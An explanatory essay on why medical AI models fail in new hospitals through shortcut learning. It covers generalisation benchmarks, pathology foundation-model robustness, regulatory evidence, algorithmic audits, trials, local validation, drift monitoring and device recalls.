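Yang and colleagues describe a "no finding" model trained on Stanford's X-rays. At Stanford, the share of sick patients it called healthy differed by only 0.1 points between women and men. On MIMIC-CXR, that share rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. No adjustment at Stanford could have corrected for a change that happened only after the move. The formula shows which group the move harmed more but not why, so a hospital would still have to find out whether the cause was positioning, a different mix of illnesses or something else.

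Developers who can't test their models elsewhere may still be able to choose a better one. Among models with nearly the best AUROC where they were trained, those whose features revealed least about patients had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than those with the smallest gaps where they were trained. Adversarial training did best of the six methods. The published *P* value for the first comparison is about 10⁻⁹³, which is too small to come from the 42 test settings alone. It was probably calculated from repeated resampling of the same results, so it makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Choosing the model whose features reveal least about patients seems reasonable, except where a characteristic like sex affects the risk of disease.

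### Why ordinary training is so hard to beat

Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods for models that will be used in new settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of them with ordinary training on seven collections of images, using a common set of tests called DomainBed. Each collection came in several versions, such as photographs and cartoons of the same things. The researchers trained on all but one version, tested on the one left out, and repeated the process, training 45,900 networks in total.

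Averaged over the seven collections, models trained the ordinary way were right 67.0% of the time. The best special method scored 67.2% and the worst 65.5%. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ordinary models beat every published result they were compared with, probably because the two researchers used a bigger network, altered the images more and tuned the settings carefully. Some of the earlier special methods may have looked better only because they were compared with weaker ordinary models.

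Every special training method assumes that something stays the same in the new setting, and nobody can check this before seeing the new data. For example, invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict the label in the same way at every training hospital. If a scanner mark meets that condition, the method can keep it as a predictor.

DomainBed's datasets were not medical. *WILDS* (2020) added more realistic tests, including one in which a model must detect tumours in lymph node slides from a hospital that was not in its training data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that did well on artificial shifts still had large losses on natural shifts like these.

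Salaudeen (2025) replies in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these are mostly the wrong tests. A method that removes shortcuts can show a benefit only where the shortcuts do harm, and in many popular benchmarks they don't. In the scanner example, suppose the mark still appears on 90% of sick patients' images and 10% of healthy ones at the new hospital. A model that uses the mark then scores 90%, while one that uses the true sign scores 85%. The model that uses the true sign does better only if the mark's accuracy falls below 85%.

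The WILDS tumour test may have this problem. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that half the image patches in both the training and test sets contain a tumour. If half the patches from each training hospital also do, recognising the hospital gives no clue to the diagnosis, as in the experiment by Zech and colleagues where pneumonia was equally common at both sites. The test's 85,054 patches from the new hospital also come from only ten slides.

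Colored MNIST is the exception in DomainBed because its colours become misleading in one part of the data. Invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% there, against 58.5% for ordinary training, when the researchers chose each method's settings using data from the test part. When they used the training parts alone, as developers normally have to, both methods scored about 52%.

Salaudeen's reply explains the benchmark results well, but it could also be used to defend ordinary training. If shortcuts seldom do harm in data from real hospitals, perhaps developers shouldn't worry about them much. That may often be right for average accuracy, but it is less convincing for small groups, since the OODSelect study found large sets of patients for whom the usual trend was reversed. The two kinds of benchmark are also compatible. The remedies made a very large difference in Müller and Berens's tests,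 where they built a strong shortcut into the data and then reversed it.

### Does scale help?

A developer might hope to avoid brittleness by starting from a foundation model trained on millions of images. Pathology is a good field for testing this because several such models exist and each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue slightly differently.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 small images of five types of cancer from five centres. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar lists are neighbours. The researchers looked at each image's 50 nearest neighbours and calculated:

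robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

The index divides the number of neighbours that share the cancer type by the number that share the centre, so 30 and 40 give 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of the older Phikon it was meant to improve on. A simple classifier could use Phikon-v2's output to identify the centre an image came from with 99.3% accuracy.

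This affected diagnoses, as the researchers found when they classified each image by its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. For two cancer types with images from all five centres, a fifth of those neighbours would by chance have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, so the model was in effect matching images by centre instead of by cancer.

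A larger study followed in June 2026. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a benchmark, PathoROB, that covers 20 foundation models, 34 medical centres and about 100,000 images. The centre an image came from could be predicted from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy, and every model had some weakness. One classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant sample normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

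PathoROB uses a different index, from 0 to 1. It is the number of neighbours that share only the disease, divided by the number that share either the disease or the centre but not both. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

So scale seems to help, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* cites a study that scanned the same slides on different machines and found that neither model size nor the amount of training data reliably predicted robustness. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) concludes that diverse data are more valuable than a larger volume. That makes sense, because another million slides from the same laboratory would add new patients but no new stain variation.

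Large-scale pretraining does help. In *Comparative Analysis of Pathology Foundation Models for Automated Detection*, foundation models recognised clusters of immune cells in tumours better than a network pretrained on everyday photographs. They did worse in head and neck cancers, where the tissue is more varied. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* treats pretraining and special training methods as complementary, because an independent clinical benchmark found that foundation models' performance still varied appreciably between sites.

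Some of the most encouraging results come from combining the two. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) used eight foundation models to predict how patients with bowel cancer would fare. With ordinary training, the predictions often changed with the laboratory or scanner. Two slides from the same patient received the same classification 85–91% of the time for most of the models, and about 75% of the time for the worst one.

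The researchers had scans of the same tissue from several machines, so they added a penalty for giving those scans different scores and another for giving matching areas different features. Agreement rose above 93% for six of the eight models. On a second task, predicting whether an early cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, removing the scanner's influence made Virchow2's predictions more accurate as well as more consistent. Its agreement rose from 80% to 97% and its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.73. But penalties that were too strong reduced accuracy, and the best strength varied widely between models and tasks.

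Developers can also adjust the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* trained seven foundation models to give matching numbers to the same spot of tissue across 13 versions of the standard stain and seven scanners. Their PathoROB scores rose from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91, while accuracy on PathoROB's own classification tasks hardly changed. These scores slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Calibration got worse for several models. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applied a similar idea to ten models.

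PathoROB has already given companies a reason to compete on robustness. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its model is the most robust in pathology and one of the most accurate. Aignostics, which helped to develop the model, also helped to create PathoROB, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### The price of giving up a shortcut

In the bowel cancer study, the scanner was mostly a distraction, and the models improved when they ignored it. A real shortcut, by contrast, makes a model more accurate at the training hospital, so a developer who removes one should expect a lower score on held-out patients from that hospital, much as Mouton and colleagues found with fragile patterns. In the scanner example, the drop is ten points.

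Developers can unintentionally select a model that relies on a shortcut. They usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on data from the training source. On Colored MNIST, this selection method alone erased the advantage of invariant risk minimisation, because the versions that ignored colour scored worse on the data used to choose between them.

Companies also have a commercial incentive not to remove the mark. Yang and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies assessed their own products for American regulators, who did not require tests on data from another source. If two companies sold models for the hospital with the two scanners, the one that had removed the mark would have to explain why its product was ten points less accurate.

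## What tests catch these failures before and after a model reaches patients?

A hospital comparing those two products would see only that one scored ten points higher. To choose the other, it would need a test that showed what the higher score depended on. Developers, regulators and hospitals can all run such tests, and each can detect different failures.

### Shuffling the pixels

Developers often have no data from a second hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a test that works without it. The developer puts the pixels of every training image in random order, so that even a radiologist could not find the lungs. The shuffled image still has the same number of dark and bright pixels as the original, and this mix varies between scanners and settings. The developer then trains a new model on the shuffled images.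 If its AUROC on shuffled test images is well above 0.5, the data probably contain cues that have little to do with anatomy, and the ordinary model may be using them. The researchers subtract the excess:

estimated AUROC elsewhere = AUROC at home − AUROC on shuffled data + 0.5

Models trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUROC of 0.85 on X-rays from the same dataset and 0.63 on shuffled images, which gives an estimate of 0.72 for X-rays from elsewhere. Their actual AUROC was 0.73 on X-rays from Stanford and 0.76 on those from the NIH. The researchers tried the method on 13 datasets, including CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and hospital discharge summaries, whose words and letters they shuffled. On average, the AUROC on data from elsewhere was 0.20 lower than on data from the original source and 0.04 higher than the estimate.

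The worst estimate was for heart tracings, at 0.52 when the true figure was 0.70. One of the conditions in that test was thickened heart muscle, which often produces larger voltages. Shuffling doesn't remove this difference, so the method may have counted a real sign of disease as a shortcut. For models trained on Stanford's X-rays, the ordinary score on Stanford's own data was slightly closer to the true figure than the estimate.

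The test also misses shortcuts that depend on position. If a marker is on the left in sick patients' images and on the right in healthy ones, the mix of pixels is the same in both. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest other ways to hide the disease, such as covering the lungs and checking whether a model can still "detect" pneumonia. Every version of the test estimates average performance, not performance in small groups.

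### What regulators require and what companies publish

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,614 devices on its list of AI products in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of them used generative AI. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that when the list had 1,247 entries, 96% had come through a route called 510(k). A company using this route must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, it does not have to provide independent evidence of safety and effectiveness.

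Hospitals can read the FDA's public summary of a device, but many summaries contain little about the patients in the tests. Bissoto and colleagues cite a scoping review of 692 devices in which fewer than 4% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported their ages. The review counted any summary that gave ages, so the share that reported accuracy for each age group was probably lower.

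Reporting has improved a little. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices from 2024 and found that 15.5% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity and less than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Applied Radiology's *Gaps in Clinical Data for FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 903 devices, 55.9% of which had public clinical performance data when the FDA cleared them.

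*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* points out that companies may submit information that the public summaries leave out, so the FDA may have known more than these figures show. But a hospital has only the summary. Even complete figures by age, sex and race would not have revealed the chest-drain problem.

The FDA has begun to pay more attention to what happens after approval. A company can now submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates so that the company can make them without a new application. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces this policy from a 2019 proposal to final guidance in December 2024, followed in 2025 by draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. About one in six of the 2024 devices had such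 a plan. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use.

In August 2026, a discussion paper from the FDA (2026) proposed assessing generative AI somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that companies might also have to monitor the foundation model their product is built on, which another company may update. The FDA paper imposes no requirements.

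In the European Union, medical devices already need clinical evaluation under the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act adds duties on risk management, data quality and transparency for high-risk systems, but lawmakers postponed these in 2026. They will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Some of them may be dropped before then, because on 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both laws, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports.

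### The medical algorithmic audit

A developer or hospital can do much more than the law requires. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding how a model fails. Under this procedure, a correct output counts as an error if the model clearly reached it in a flawed way, because the same flaw is likely to produce wrong answers later. Beth's result is therefore an error, because the model flagged her cancer on the basis of a sonographer's crosses.

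The auditors first write down what the model is for, whom it should help and which outcomes would be unacceptable. They then map the patient's path through the hospital, including where the images come from and who acts on the result, and list what could go wrong at each point. They rank these risks by severity, frequency and, where possible, how easily staff would notice the failure.

In an audit of a model for hip fractures, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored the severity and frequency of errors from 1 to 4. Engineers usually multiply such scores. A fatal error that happens at most once in six months would then score 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a trivial error that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues intend the product only for ranking risks, but it could still rank a rare, deadly failure too low.

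Next, the auditors collect documents and data, such as a description of the training patients, earlier test results and a labelled set of cases. They also need a way to run the model on new images. They can do most of the work without the model's internal numbers, which companies rarely provide.

Testing consists of looking for a pattern in the model's errors, measuring its performance in subgroups, and changing the inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays.

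The hip-fracture audit shows how these parts work together. Abnormal bones and joints appeared repeatedly among the model's errors, so the auditors labelled every such hip in the test data. The model got half of them wrong, compared with 2.5% of all cases. The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) reports that the audit also found a drop in sensitivity at the threshold chosen in advance. The auditors found both problems before the model was in clinical use.

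Finally, the auditors decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model or move its threshold, and a hospital can add human checks, restrict the model's use or withdraw it. The hip-fracture team considered excluding patients with deformed hips if further monitoring confirmed the problem. The exclusion would work only if someone recognised the deformity before the model read the X-ray. Liu and colleagues also warn that exclusions could create a two-tier service in which some groups receive worse care.

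An audit depends heavily on the people who do it, and Liu and colleagues say that clinicians with the right training are rare. They also say that a poor result in a small subgroup needs to be confirmed in a larger sample. Still, an audit is the only test in this section designed to find both hidden subgroups and shortcuts.

### What a randomised trial adds

Unlike an audit, a randomised trial can show whether patients are better off when doctors use the model, because chance decides which patients receive care with it. Few products have been through one. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials. Three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. In radiology, which accounts for most of the devices, Lunde found trials for three out of 1,059. The search may have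 missed some trials because their records did not name the product.

The largest success so far is a Swedish trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results showed that using AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

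The researchers counted a cancer as missed if it was diagnosed between one screening and the next, which avoided relying on a radiologist's opinion of old images. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, would also rise if screening found more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial is strong evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers, but weaker evidence that it improved women's health.

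The 80.5% figure is an average, so it could hide poor results in a subgroup. Only a few hundred women in each group had cancer, so a rare type that made up 5% of cancers would account for about 20 cases in each group. If radiologists caught 15 of 20 without AI and none with it, the researchers would notice, provided someone had recorded the cancer type, but a fall from 15 to 11 could easily be due to chance.

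A trial can also miss a shortcut that works at the sites where the trial takes place. But unlike a test on stored images, it tests the software together with the radiologists who use it, including any who trust it too much or ignore it.

### Should each hospital run its own test?

Futoma and colleagues argued in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (2020) that researchers put too much weight on whether a model works everywhere. In their view, a model that relies on one hospital's habits may be very useful there, and researchers should focus on understanding when and why it works. Youssef and colleagues went further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), proposing that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly.

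Local testing is valuable because even a good model may need a different threshold at each hospital, as the new sepsis model did. But local tests are poor at exposing shortcuts. The hospital with the two scanners could test its model every year and get 95% each time until it replaced the scanners. A test at a hospital without the marks would reveal the problem at once.

Local tests are also imprecise for rare types of patients. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 1% of them show a collapsed lung, and 5% of the patients with a collapsed lung belong to a subgroup on which the model might fail. The hospital will see 200 collapsed lungs a year but only ten in the subgroup. The table shows how precisely the hospital could measure a sensitivity of 90%.

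| Patients with a collapsed lung | Cases | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, one year | 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |
| Subgroup, one year | 10 | 9 | 55% to almost 100% |
| Subgroup, four years | 40 | 36 | 76% to 97% |
| Subgroup, ten years | 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |

One year is enough to check the model's overall sensitivity, but the subgroup result would be compatible with both a nearly perfect model and one that misses more than four cases in ten. Real studies have the same problem. Liu and colleagues reprint results from a Beijing study in which an eye-disease system had a sensitivity of 94.4%, with an interval from 72.7% to 99.9%.

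To measure the model's sensitivity in the subgroup to within about five percentage points, the hospital would need roughly 140 cases, or 14 years' worth. It could search its archives, but many of the old images would come from scanners it no longer uses. Fourteen similar hospitals could collect enough cases in one year by pooling their results. This would be a return to a form of general external validation. It would work well for a failure that occurs everywhere, such as missing a rare disease. If the failure came from one hospital's scanner, results from the other 13 would make it harder to detect.

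Hospitals therefore seem to need both local and external tests. They can use a local test to set the threshold and catch a large drop in performance, but they need data from many places to detect failures in rare subgroups and reliance on shortcuts. I agree with Youssef and colleagues that local tests should be repeated, but I think they are wrong to want them to replace external ones.

### Watching a model in use

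A model that passes every test can still get worse later, as scanners, patients and treatments change. This is called drift, and hospitals can look for it in the model's inputs, its outputs or its accuracy.

Hospitals can easily monitor a model's inputs and outputs because they don't need to know the patients' true diagnoses to do so. If a model normally flags 15% of patients and that drops to 8% in the week a new scanner arrives, the hospital can investigate immediately. But the same drop could mean fewer patients are sick, and a failure in a small subgroup would hardly change the total. The confidence signals that can warn about individual patients are also easy to track, but they tend to miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

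Accuracy is a better guide, but measuring it requires the true diagnoses. These may take months or years to arrive, as they did for the Swedish women whose cancers appeared between screenings. Some never arrive, because doctors seldom do further tests on patients the model has cleared.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a model flags 80 of them and misses 20. Biopsies confirm the 80, and five of the other 20 return within the year with symptoms. The hospital knows of 85 cancers, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 94% when it is really 80%. If true sensitivity then falls to 60%, and a quarter of the missed patients again return, the hospital will know of 70 cancers, 60 of which the model caught. Apparent sensitivity will then be 86%, a drop of eight points when the real drop is 20.

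The hospital could correct for this by testing a random sample of the patients the model clears. At the start of this example, 100 such tests would find only about two missed cancers, so the check would be slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues suggest using weaker evidence, such as staff complaints and registers of harm, and being open about its limits.

Successful alerts can also distort the performance figures. If an alert leads a doctor to give treatment that prevents sepsis, the record will show a false alarm. Retraining the model on such records could teach it not to flag the kind of patients it had helped.

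Drift can escape notice even when a hospital monitors a model. One model predicts which cancer patients are likely to die within months, so that doctors can talk to them about the care they want. Parikh and colleagues found that the share of these patients it identified fell by about 7 percentage points during the COVID-19 pandemic. Patients were having fewer blood tests, which may have left the model with less information. Its AUROC and calibration changed little, so a hospital that tracked only those measures could have missed the decline. Most models predict outcomes that hospitals record less reliably than deaths, which can make drift even harder to detect.

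Some hospitals may prefer to decide in advance when to stop using a model, to avoid an argument in the middle of a crisis. Liu and colleagues describe hard stops, minimum levels of performance below which staff switch a model off at once. Hard stops work for overall performance, but a hard stop at 80% sensitivity would often switch off a good model if applied to subgroups with ten cases a year each. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would catch seven or fewer of the ten cases in a given subgroup about once every 14 years, so a hospital that watched 20 subgroups would have a false alarm in most years.

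### What recalls and incident reports show

When other checks fail, a company may have to recall its product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices on the FDA's list and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

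Such an error can have many causes besides brittleness, such as a programming mistake that attaches a result to the wrong patient. A recall may also concern a part of the device that has nothing to do with AI. Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. Better testing might have prevented some of these recalls, but the two groups of devices may also have differed in how widely hospitals used them and in the kind of company that made them.

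*More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) examines 266 incident reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data entering the device contributed to 82% of the reported incidents. Some of these may have been brittle failures, in which a model failed on an image that a doctor could read, but others involved images that nobody could have used. Only 7% of the reports concerned how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm.

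Neither study can show how often models fail, because someone has to notice a failure before reporting it. People notice when a scanner stops working, but a cancer that a model misses looks like any other missed cancer, so the doctor may not suspect the software. The European Commission has proposed giving companies 30 days instead of 15 to report some serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). For failures like these, the deadline matters less than whether anyone recognises them. Dora's cancer might eventually lead to a report if her clinic compared the scan with the model's result, but Beth's would not, because the model was right.
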